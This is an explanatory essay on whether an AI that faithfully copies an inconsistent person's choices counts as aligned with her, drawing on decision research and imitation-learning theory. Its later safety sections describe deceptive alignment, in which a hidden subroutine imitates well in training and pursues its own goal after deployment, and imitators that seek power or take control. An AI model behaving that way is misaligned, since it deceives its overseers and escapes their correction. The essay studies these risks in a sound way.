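# Is an AI that faithfully imitates an inconsistent person aligned with that person?

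## How people's choices conflict, and how a machine learns to copy them

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably act in accordance with the values of one or more people. When a system serves a single person, its designers need some account of what that person values. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers commonly borrow an account from economics, in which a person's choices reveal their preferences. Economists call these revealed preferences. The method works best when a person's choices are consistent, and often they are not. One response is to have the AI choose as the person would, inconsistencies included, instead of looking for a consistent preference behind the choices. Is such an AI aligned with the person?

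Ruth, an invented person, makes choices that conflict. At a fair she can choose between a raffle ticket with a 90 per cent chance of $10 and one with a 10 per cent chance of $90. She chooses the first, but when a friend asks what she would sell each ticket for, she says $8 for the first and $15 for the second. In March she agrees to a medical treatment after her doctor tells her that 90 of 100 patients recover. In April she cancels it after reading in a leaflet that 10 of 100 do not. While looking for a flat, she prefers A to B because A is cheaper and its commute is only ten minutes longer, and she prefers B to C for the same reason, but she prefers C to A because twenty extra minutes is too much. She also bought a rowing machine, used it twice, and regrets buying it.

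An AI that imitated Ruth closely enough would do all of this too. Whether that would help her depends partly on the nature of these inconsistencies, which became famous through simple experiments.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Ruth's behaviour with the tickets is a preference reversal, which means choosing one option over another but putting a higher price on the one rejected. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tried to produce such reversals using pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal expected value (the average winnings over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The expected values are $3.95 and $3.94.

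In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) always reversed their preference, asking more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The bets were hypothetical, so the two psychologists ran another experiment with 14 students, who received lengthy instructions, went through every question three times and played for money on a roulette wheel. Six always reversed and five sometimes did.

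Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet differently from how they choose between two bets. To price a bet, a person starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Prices from the first experiment support this explanation. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below it.

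They used a small model to test whether simple carelessness could explain the conflict. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, the same in both tasks, and misreports that preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The observed mix of choices and prices then determines the product *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.295 for the first experiment. No probability gives a product above 0.25, so errors of this kind cannot fully explain the results.

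O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, have since tested a more flexible model of noise, in which people differ both in their tastes and in how erratically they answer. Under this model, a group's overall choices and prices can diverge even if nobody's preferences change, and 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments they examined are consistent with stable preferences. Data that link each person's choices to the same person's prices allow a sharper test. In that test, assuming that tastes and noise both follow a bell curve, they rejected stability in roughly 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. People were more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and more cautious when pricing in the rest, which casts doubt on the old generalisation that everyone's choices and prices differ in the same direction as Ruth's. The linked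 data are the relevant kind for copying one individual, and they still count against a single stable preference.

### One problem in two wordings

Ruth's change of mind about the treatment is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by presenting the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to pick one of two programmes against it. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72 per cent) chose the first programme.

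Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one option, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option, although 400 deaths out of 600 is the same result as 200 people saved.

The explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters a little less to them. Lives saved count as gains, so saving 200 feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure thing. When outcomes are described as deaths, they count as losses, and 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

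Because separate groups answered the two versions, the experiment alone shows a shift in a population, not that any one student would have answered both ways. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes, and they liken it to a perceptual illusion more than to an error of calculation. These people violate a rule that Kahneman and Tversky call invariance, which requires that preferences between options not depend on how the options are described.

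### Preferences that run in a circle

Theories of rational choice rest on a few consistency rules, called choice axioms. The best known is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Ruth's preferences among the three flats violate it, because she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a preference cycle. Theorists worry about cycles partly because a trader could exploit hers with a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her with the flat she started with and less money.

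Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people whose choices were reliably intransitive. He used five gambles. The first gave a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00, and each one after it raised the chance by one twenty-fourth and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the chance as a black slice of a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky therefore expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates at a preliminary session, eight tended to choose this way. Those eight returned for five weekly sessions and faced every pair 20 times.

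The repetition was necessary because people don't answer the same way every time. Tversky defined a person as preferring *x* to *y* if P(*x*, *y*), the probability that the person picks *x* from that pair, is above ½. In a cycle, P(*x*, *y*) and P(*y*, *z*) are both above ½ while P(*x*, *z*) is below it. Six of the eight students had such cycles, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. One student chose each gamble over the next one on the list between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, but chose the last gamble over the first 85 per cent of the time.

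Later studies disputed the finding. Tversky had selected participants who showed the tendency, and when Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave the same gambles to hundreds of people, very few produced the same cycle twice. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined Tversky's own data and argued that unambiguous evidence was still lacking. Choice frequencies can form a cycle even when the person has a consistent ranking every time they choose. For example, a person might rank three options A over B over C on some days, B over C over A on others, and C over A over B on the rest, each equally often. Over many days, this person would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

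Response times can help distinguish real cycles from slips. People tend to be slow and erratic when two options seem about equally good, and fast when one seems clearly better, so a cycle made of slips ought to contain some slow choices. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reanalysed two sets of repeated choices between gambles. In one set, 54 per cent of the apparent cycles consisted entirely of fast choices, and in the other, 90 per cent did. A stricter test, which uses the whole distribution of response times, also left a substantial share of cycles that no transitive ranking with added noise could explain. Some people therefore do seem to have real cycles, though Tversky's eight students were hand-picked and so can't show how many people do. The most common kind in the reanalysis resembles Ruth's flat-hunting, in that people accept a chain of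 small trade-offs and then refuse the large one they add up to.

### Noise, pattern and regret

These disputes all depend on separating random variation from systematic inconsistency. If Ruth orders tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday for no reason, the variation is random. An inconsistency is systematic when an observer could predict it from the wording, the task or the other options. Birnbaum and Gutierrez measure the random part by giving people the same choice twice. If people slip with probability *e* on each occasion, a share 2*e*(1 − *e*) of them will answer differently the second time, so if 32 per cent switch, *e* is 0.2.

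AI researchers usually represent random variation with a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)])

Here P(*c*) is the probability of choosing option *c*, E[U(*c*)] is the option's expected utility (how good its outcomes are for the person, on average), and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. With β = 1 and two options one unit of utility apart, the person picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such noise does not account for framing effects and other systematic deviations. If utility depends on outcomes, and rewording the disease problem does not change them, the formula predicts the same mix of answers to both versions.

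Regret is the wish to have chosen otherwise. Ruth felt it after the rowing machine arrived. Such regret does not prove that the choice was inconsistent, or even mistaken. A householder who insures against fire and has no fire may wish the premium back, but the decision was still sound. People also anticipate regret, which can change what they choose, as when Ruth pays extra for a refundable train ticket. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory, which builds anticipated regret into the comparison of options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list it among the theories that permit cycles. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez, it remains controversial whether people show the particular cycles that regret theory predicts.

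A machine that imitates Ruth learns from a record of her behaviour. Expected regret has already shaped the choices in that record, but regret in hindsight shows up there only if she acts on it, by returning the rowing machine or by deciding against the next one.

### From a record of choices to a copy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A person's policy describes how they would actually choose. Imitation learning trains a system to predict a person's actions from recorded examples and then to act as predicted. Its simplest form is called behavioural cloning.

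It starts with a record of pairs, each made up of a situation and what the person did in it: these two tickets were on offer, and Ruth took this one. A model, typically a neural network, takes in a situation and assigns a probability to every available action. Before training, these probabilities bear no relation to Ruth. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, a little at a time and across the whole record, so that the actions she took become more probable. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

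log *f*(*a* | *s*)

where *s* is a recorded situation, *a* is the action the person took in it, and *f*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model assigns to that action. After training, the model can act. It takes in a new situation, computes the probabilities and draws an action from them.

Suppose Ruth faced the same two tickets ten times and took the likely $10 seven times. If the model gives that ticket probability *q*, training increases 7 log *q* + 3 log(1 − *q*), which is greatest at *q* = 0.7. The model therefore learns to choose the ticket as often as Ruth did. Suppose the record also includes how each medical decision was worded. The best-scoring model will then accept under one wording and refuse under the other, as she did, because the formula has no term for whether a choice was wise, fit her other choices, or led to regret.

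Engineers seldom use the method on people like Ruth. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes robots and virtual characters learning from expert demonstrations, where the aim is to do a task well. But the calculation is the same whoever supplies the record. No record covers everything, so the model must also predict what Ruth would do in situations she has never faced. "Faithful" can mean several things, depending on which of her actions those predictions have to match.

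Copying people is an ordinary technique in machine learning. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that image-recognition systems copy the people who label pictures and that translation systems copy human translators. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also start by imitating people. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model only continues the text it receives, in the manner of the human writing on which it trained. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that they often also use synthetic data, which they generate from written specifications. This later training makes the models less like people, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). Today's assistants are therefore not copies of their users, and one that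 copied Ruth would have to learn from a record of her own choices.

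## What the proposed definition says

Imitation learning suggests a simple standard: an AI is aligned with a person if its policy equals that person's policy. Write *p*(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *f*(*a* | *s*), as before, for the probability that the AI takes it. The condition is

*f*(*a* | *s*) = *p*(*a* | *s*) for every situation *s* and every action *a*.

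If Ruth takes the likely $10 seven times in ten, an aligned AI also takes it seven times in ten, whether or not she is right to. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also let the copied policy be any policy, good or bad. But they judge a copy by how much reward it earns compared with the original, so a copy that earned more reward would pass their test but would not count as aligned under the proposed definition.

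More familiar definitions rely on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise the usual standard for a single person, that the AI should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. *Position* (2024), a review of research on alignment between people and AI, lists several variants, including doing what a person's behaviour reveals they prefer and doing what they would want if they were rational and informed. All of these require a preference. The tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, starts from the textbook assumption that preferences are complete and transitive, so that a score for each option can represent them. No such scores can represent Ruth's cycle, because flat A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. But she still has a policy, so the proposed definition applies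 to her as it does to anyone else.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls a system of this kind a copycat and says its main attraction is safety, since it would seem never to do anything its user wouldn't do. Ruth has never been a computer program, so to define what she would do in the AI's situation, Christiano imagines her operating the AI by remote control, still acting in her own interest, with her outputs in the same format as the AI's. She would know things that the AI's sensors do not pick up, but the system has to predict her actions from the sensor data alone.

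Some of what looks like random variation in a record of choices may have reasons that the record leaves out. Suppose Ruth drinks tea on the three days in ten when she has a headache and coffee on the other days, and the AI cannot detect headaches. The best it can do is order tea at random on three days in ten. It would order tea as often as Ruth does, but mostly on days when she would have chosen coffee.

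### Three ways to copy Ruth

The definition also does not specify how much of the past belongs to a "situation", or whether the copy must keep the random variation. For an inconsistent person, this allows at least three readings. The names used for them below are not established terms.

A choice-by-choice copy responds only to the current options and how they are presented, with no memory of earlier choices. It usually chooses the ticket with the likely $10 prize, then asks a higher price for the other ticket. It accepts the treatment when it is described in the doctor's words but refuses it when it is described in the leaflet's. It will pay for each swap of flat A for C, C for B and B for A, for as long as someone keeps offering. It buys the rowing machine, and when the same advertisement appears a month later, it is as likely to buy another, because the first purchase is not part of the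 situation it responds to.

A whole-conduct copy reproduces Ruth's behaviour over time, so the situation it responds to includes her earlier choices and how they turned out. At first it makes the same conflicting choices she did, and later it corrects them only as much as she would. If Ruth would notice on her second trip around the flats that she was paying to go in a circle, and stop, the copy stops there too. If she would settle on one answer after seeing the leaflet next to the doctor's letter, so does the copy, and it returns the rowing machine if she would. But if she would not mind the clash between her choice and her prices, the copy leaves it unresolved.

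Chess programs that imitate people differ in a similar way. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) builds on Maia-2, which predicts a player's move from the current position, and contrasts it with Allie, which needs every move since the start of the game. Ignoring the history makes the prediction only slightly worse, because a chess position contains most of what matters for the next move, whereas the options in front of Ruth contain much less of what matters to her.

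A smoothed copy always takes the person's most likely or average choice. Ruth takes the likely $10 seven times in ten, but her smoothed copy takes it every time. Otherwise it behaves much like the choice-by-choice copy. It still reverses its preference over the tickets, changes its answer with the wording and chooses among the flats in a circle, because in each case the conflicting answers are her usual ones. It also doesn't learn from regret unless its designer gives it a memory. A smoothed copy of anyone whose choices vary does not meet the definition, but it is included here because a designer who judges an AI by how often it picks what the person picks will get one.

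Smoothing can even create an inconsistency. The person in the discussion of Tversky's gambles ranks A, B and C consistently on any one day but changes the ranking between days. Suppose copies of this person face all three pairs in one morning. The choice-by-choice copy picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability two-thirds each. Because it makes each choice separately, its choices form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one-third. The smoothed copy's choices form a cycle every time. To stay consistent, as the person does, a copy has to take account of what it has already chosen that morning.

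A version of this problem came up in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion started by the AI researcher Michael Cohen. In Cohen's scheme, the system holds many models of the people it imitates, weighted by how well each fits the record, and draws its actions from the mixture. A commenter objected that one action might come from a model that assumes good weather and the next from a model that assumes bad weather, so the system could give two different answers to the same question about the weather. Cohen proposed drawing a whole run of actions together, which amounts to choosing one model and keeping it until a human next acts. Cohen conceded that the system's actions before a human's action could still be inconsistent with those after it.

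### What training minimises

Engineers usually reverse the sign of the training objective, the average of log *f*(*a* | *s*), and speak of minimising the log loss. For a single situation, and with a long enough record, the loss splits into two parts, as *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) sets out:

−Σ *p*(*a*) log *f*(*a*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *f*)

The first part, H(*p*), is the entropy of the person's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the person to the copy:

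KL(*p* ‖ *f*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *f*(*a*)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the AI's probabilities are the same as the person's. Training cannot change the entropy, which depends on the person alone, so it can reduce the loss only by reducing the divergence. So given enough data and a flexible enough model, standard training leads towards equal policies, at least in situations that the record covers.

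### Agreeing with a person more often than a perfect copy would

Suppose a person picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, with no pattern to it. A copy that samples at the same rates has a divergence of zero, but it will match the person's next choice only 58 per cent of the time. Both pick A with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both pick B with probability 0.3², or 0.09. A copy that always picks A will match the person's next choice 70 per cent of the time.

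| How often the copy picks A | Agreement with the person's next choice | Log loss | KL(*p* ‖ *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 100% | 70% | infinite | infinite |

Agreement keeps rising as the copy picks A more often, even beyond 70 per cent, where the copy becomes less faithful. A copy that always picks A would match the person's choice 70 per cent of the time, whereas the person would match their own previous choice only 58 per cent of the time.

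*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* applies the same arithmetic to a task with two buttons, one of which pays out on 70 per cent of trials and the other on 30. Someone who matches these probabilities, pressing the buttons in those proportions, wins 58 per cent of the time, while someone who always presses the better one wins 70 per cent. Matching is a mistake for a player who wants the rewards, and for a forecaster who has to guess Ruth's next order, but it is correct for a system whose task is to act as Ruth does.

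A score that only counts right and wrong guesses also cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. A model that gives A a 51 per cent chance does as well as one that gives it 99 per cent. The log score does distinguish them, and only the true probability gets the best average result. The two measures conflict because the person's choices vary randomly, or in a way that looks random to the AI. If the person always picks A, the conflict disappears, because the copy that always picks A is best on both measures.

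Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) found something similar in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, where they built models of 16 chess champions. A model that always played its most probable move matched the champion's move 45.5 per cent of the time. Adding a short search through possible continuations cut this to 26.3 per cent but brought the overall mix of moves closer to the champion's. The average divergence fell from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means identical. (Two sets of games by the same champion differed by 0.046.) They caution that part of the improvement may come from blurring in the search and in the measurement. The divergence measure also pools moves from all positions, so a model could score well by playing the right kinds of moves in the wrong places. The experiment shows that move matching can get worse while divergence improves, but not that the searching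 model was closer to each champion's policy.

Smoothing can make a copy better than the original. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1000. When the model almost always played its most probable move, it reached a rating of about 1500. They also prove, for an idealised case, that a model that samples moves at the rates it has learned cannot beat the best player it learned from. Most of the gain in their experiments comes from averaging out the errors of many players, but a related proof covers a single expert who knows the best move and sometimes plays at random. A smoothed copy of that expert always plays the best move.

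Smoothing helps Ruth only where her usual choice is the better one. If she means to go running every morning but stays in bed seven mornings in ten, her smoothed copy never runs. Hanna (2026) handles bad choices more directly in *Amadeus*. Hanna trains models of eight elite chess players, restricts each to its five most probable moves, and makes a move less likely the worse a chess engine rates it. This goes beyond smoothing because the engine's ratings, rather than the player's own judgement, determine which moves count as poor.

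Averaging, the other way to smooth, can also be dangerous. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle. A copy that can represent only one steering angle, plus some fixed noise, learns the average of the two and drives into the obstacle, which the driver never did.

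### When the machine cannot do what the person does

So far the copy could in principle match the person exactly. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a case where it can't. A person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only in ten seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Christiano argues that, by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

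The measures do not all give the same result. If the robot fails with probability *x* and otherwise stacks slowly, it does the same thing as the person only when both fail, which has probability 0.05*x*. That probability is highest, at 5 per cent, when the robot always fails (*x* = 1), so Christiano is right when the measure is the rate of agreement.

With KL divergence, the result depends on the direction. Christiano's claim holds for KL(*f* ‖ *p*), with the robot first, which is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does, and log 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails. Behavioural cloning minimises the opposite direction, KL(*p* ‖ *f*), which is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person stacks quickly and the robot never can. *TMPO* (2026) states the general rule that a copy that never does something the original does incurs an infinite penalty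 if the original comes first, but no penalty for the omission itself if the copy comes first.

Cohen's reply relies on the direction that starts with the person. Cohen describes imitation as predicting the person as well as the evidence allows, and expects an imitator to learn everything the person does, as far as it is capable. On this view, a failure like the robot's would come from too little data or a poor approximation. Cohen adds that wanting the robot simply to get the blocks stacked is wishing for a safe AI that is more capable than an imitator.

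Changing the direction of the divergence still doesn't solve the robot's problem. If the divergence is infinite for every option, it gives no reason to choose slow stacking. If the robot could manage a fast stack once in a thousand attempts, the divergence would be finite, but it would again be smallest when the robot failed the other 999 times. Slow successes wouldn't reduce it, because the person never produces any.

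Cohen's reply is stronger in the setting it was written for. Cohen's imitators copy people typing at a keyboard, and a machine can produce any keystroke that a person can. Cohen also assumes that the true policy is among the candidates, an assumption that Foster and colleagues call realizability. When this assumption fails, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes a misspecification error that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove. The disagreement between Christiano and Cohen therefore depends largely on whether the machine has the person's abilities in the task at hand.

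An assistant may easily have no policy available that exactly matches the person's. Suppose Ruth pays 95 per cent of her bills by phone and forgets the rest, and her assistant can send emails but not make calls. She would want it to pay by email, but she has never done that herself. The exact definition can't be used to choose a policy for the assistant, because none of those available equals hers. Choosing the policy "as close as possible" to hers has no meaning until someone picks a measure of closeness, and by the measures that favour the failing robot, the assistant should forget every bill.

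In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests a partial remedy in which the person performs the task in a way the machine can copy. An evaluator tries to tell the two apart while each tries to pass for the other, but the person must always complete the task. In the block-stacking example, the person would learn to stack slowly. The method works only if both can do the task in some way that looks the same to the evaluator. It would fail for crossing a room, for example, if one could only walk and the other could only crawl. Cohen doubted that the method improves on plain imitation. The method also departs from the proposed definition, because the machine copies how the person acts when setting it an example rather than how the person would otherwise act.

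### What in a person an AI could match

The definition compares behaviour and leaves aside the mind that produces it. Jan Kulveit's best guess, in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, is that a mind has many parts, each responsible for something different, such as hunger or social status, and that decisions result from how those parts compete and bargain. If so, it is unclear what in the person an AI would be aligned with.

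Kulveit distinguishes four ways an AI could be aligned with a person. It could be aligned with the mind's outputs without asking the person anything, as in proposals that rely on the person's approval. It could be aligned with those outputs and also ask the person questions. It could be aligned with the whole system, including how its parts settle their conflicts. Or the standard could be indirect, so that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what the person wants it to do.

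If the AI may ask questions, it can influence which part of the mind answers. An AI that asked Ruth about her treatment could get either answer by using either the doctor's wording or the leaflet's. The indirect standard relies on the AI to do much of the work of understanding the person, and Kulveit doubts that the standard gives a single answer.

Alignment with the whole system comes closest to equal policies, especially the whole-conduct copy, because that copy also reproduces how Ruth's conflicts play out. Kulveit's example is a neural network trained on a large amount of human data. A commenter said this sounded like imitation learning again, and Kulveit answered that forcing the four notions into familiar categories mostly produces confusion. The network differs from an imitator in at least one way, because it predicts what a person would want or approve of rather than what the person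 would do. For example, Ruth buys some rowing machines that she doesn't approve of buying.

Kulveit also warns that if such a model grows more powerful than the person it came from, its parts may scale at different rates, and even if they all scale equally, the balance between them may shift. When Ruth looks for a flat, her concern about rent competes with her dislike of commuting, and the outcome depends partly on how much attention she can give to each. A copy with her limits would preserve that outcome. But if its developers gave it far more computing power to make it more useful, it might settle the conflict in a way Ruth never would, even though it had learned both concerns from her.

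## The case that a faithful copy is aligned

There are three reasons to call an AI aligned with Ruth even if it repeats her mistakes. The first is safety, since a faithful copy does nothing she would not do. The second is that nobody can tell from her behaviour alone which of her choices are mistakes. The third is that copying leaves Ruth, rather than a designer, to decide what is good for her.

### A copy does nothing the person would not do

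In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen imagined a household whose members take turns at a computer, typing responses to text, pictures and videos. A system learns the household's policy from the record. Cohen asked whether many such copies, running much faster than people, could stop anyone else in the world from building a dangerous AI. Cohen thought seven billion would be enough, because each could monitor one person, and that a thousand might be enough. With enough data, running them seemed safe.

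No record covers every situation, so in a more detailed version the system sometimes hands the decision back to the people. It estimates how much their next action would shift the weights on its candidate models of them. If this expected information gain is above a threshold ε, the people act. If it is below, the system acts, and its policy *f* then satisfies

KL(*p* ‖ *f*) < ε / *w*

where *p* is the people's true policy and *w* is the weight on the model that matches it. The bound holds because the expected gain is a weighted average of every candidate's divergence from *f*. None of the terms is negative, so the true model's term, *w* times its divergence, cannot exceed the total.

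Suppose a system built this way copies Ruth, with ε at 0.001 and *w* at 0.2. The divergence must then be below 0.005. If Ruth takes the likely $10 70 per cent of the time, the copy takes it between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. The bound is much looser while the true model has little weight, and it does not hold if no candidate matches Ruth's policy.

Cohen later developed the argument for safety with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They examine six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human on both counts. Advanced imitators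 will probably imitate well, they conclude, so they probably won't do this.

The argument is more convincing about extinction than about tyranny, because its premise about control is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever had the means to control all of humanity, so we can't tell from history how many people would use them. The premise about extinction doesn't depend on that history, because few people would want their own families dead, however powerful they became.

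Several of the six opposing arguments involve a subroutine that hijacks the imitator. In one version, deceptive alignment, the subroutine has its own goal. It lets the system imitate people well during training so that training doesn't remove it, then pursues its goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training, the subroutine's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that predicts people. A component that always answered "yes" would do this just as well, so training should gradually remove the subroutine. They hedge this reply because it depends on how the network is built.

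They conclude that the extinction risk from imitators is small, unlike the risk from advanced systems that plan over long periods to earn rewards. Their conclusion does not extend to today's chatbots. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe leading language models as reward-seeking agents that training holds close to a purely predictive model. They show that keeping an advanced agent close to a prediction of what a trusted person would do does not reliably control it. They propose instead keeping the agent close to an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the exact method takes too much computation to run.

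One online argument draws a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption. The assumption is that AI copies could pass a much stricter version of the Turing test, in which no statistical test could distinguish a copy from its original in any circumstances. If the world's decision-makers were replaced with their copies one at a time, and a replacement changed the probabilities of how the world would turn out, that change would distinguish the copy from its original, which contradicts the assumption. So a world run by copies would have the same chance of each outcome as a world run by the originals.

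Critics answered that a deceptive AI could pass every test and misbehave afterwards. But such an AI does not satisfy the assumption, which covers all circumstances, not only tests. The argument is therefore still valid, but it leaves open how anyone could establish that a real AI satisfies the assumption.

Even a perfect copy of Ruth would offer her limited help. If it managed her finances, she would gain some free time, but each result would be as likely as if she had managed them herself, including the purchase of the rowing machine. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that a copy won't cause human extinction guarantees her even less, because the same is true of a pocket calculator. A copy that is safe in these senses is aligned with Ruth only if the AI should do for her what she would do herself, which needs a separate argument.

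### Unsafe people and unfinished copies

The safety argument also assumes that the person is safe to copy. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, objected in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* that people may be unsafe in extreme or unusual situations, and that their copies would be too. For example, a copy might work out that it was a copy and panic, or be put in charge of other copies and grow ambitious. Cohen replied that we should ask what the real people would do if they had to choose the action. Cohen did not expect everyone to end up dead if the system had learned from well-adjusted people, however strange the situation became.

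That reply addresses extinction, but Dai also fears cruelty and waste. In the comments on a later proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Dai worries about people doing terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies. Cole Wyeth, who wrote the post, replies that a society of copies would need effective government and careful selection of its first members. The need for these safeguards suggests that fidelity alone would not make the copies safe.

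Dai's objection affects the proposed definition differently, because the definition requires equal policies in every situation. If Ruth would become a tyrant when given enough power, a faithful copy with that power would become one too, and would still count as aligned with her, though not with her neighbours. As *3. Uploading* puts it, copies of people are not aligned with humans in general because humans are not aligned with one another. The case is harder for the definition if Ruth, as she is now, would be horrified to learn what she would do with that power.

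In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worries about copies that are nearly right. Krueger argues that because people plan, a good imitator should learn to plan too, but probably won't learn exactly how people do it. It might miss, for instance, that a person plans only for a limited period. Suppose Ruth is saving for a deposit over two years. An AI that learned to save as she does but missed her time limit might keep cancelling her holidays to save money for decades. Krueger's larger fear is that a planner without human limits would seek power as a means to almost any goal.

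Cohen answered that a learner that weighs hypotheses against the evidence would quickly reject this one, because people with unlimited plans would have tried to take over the world, and the people in the record did not. Cohen and Hutter add that a model in which people behave like ordinary people in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be a cumbersome explanation of the record.

Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument but remained undecided, because Krueger had been picturing a neural network. Such a network might learn in leaps, and it could be dangerous if it learned to plan before it learned human limits. Cohen's original plan partly addresses this worry, since the designers would freeze the policy and use it only once they were satisfied with it. But they could be satisfied too early if the record contained few situations where the limits mattered. Krueger also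 grants that small errors may be harmless, and that designers could restrict the model to rule out such planning.

### Ruth's behaviour does not show which choices are mistakes

An AI that corrected Ruth's mistakes would first have to identify them, which requires knowing what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI cannot work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

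They explain a policy with a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner *L* turns a reward function into a policy, and represents how the person pursues what they want, including any errors. An explanation fits if *L*(*R*) = *p*, where *p* is the person's policy. For simplicity, they assume that the person always does the same thing in the same situation.

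Suppose Ruth always accepts the treatment when she hears the doctor's wording and always refuses it when she reads the leaflet's. Let *R* give 1 to accepting under the doctor's wording, 1 to refusing under the leaflet's, and 0 to the other two actions. A rational planner picks the action with the highest reward, so with *R* it does what Ruth does. An anti-rational planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so it does the same with the opposite reward, −*R*, which gives −1 to each thing Ruth does and 0 to each thing she doesn't. An indifferent planner ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule. If the rule is "accept for the doctor, refuse for the leaflet", it matches her behaviour with any reward, including zero everywhere.

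Two more ordinary explanations fit as well:

| Explanation | What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Treatment under the doctor's wording, no treatment under the leaflet's | Picks what she wants most | Copying her |
| Anti-rational | The reverse | Picks what she wants least | Doing the opposite of what she does |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Anything, since it makes no difference |
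| Misled by the leaflet | Treatment | Sensibly, until the leaflet frightens her | Treating her |
| Misled by the doctor | No treatment | Sensibly, until the doctor reassures her | Not treating her |

Most people would choose one of the last two explanations, but Ruth's answers do not show which is correct, because all five predict the same behaviour. An AI would treat her very differently depending on which one it acted on.

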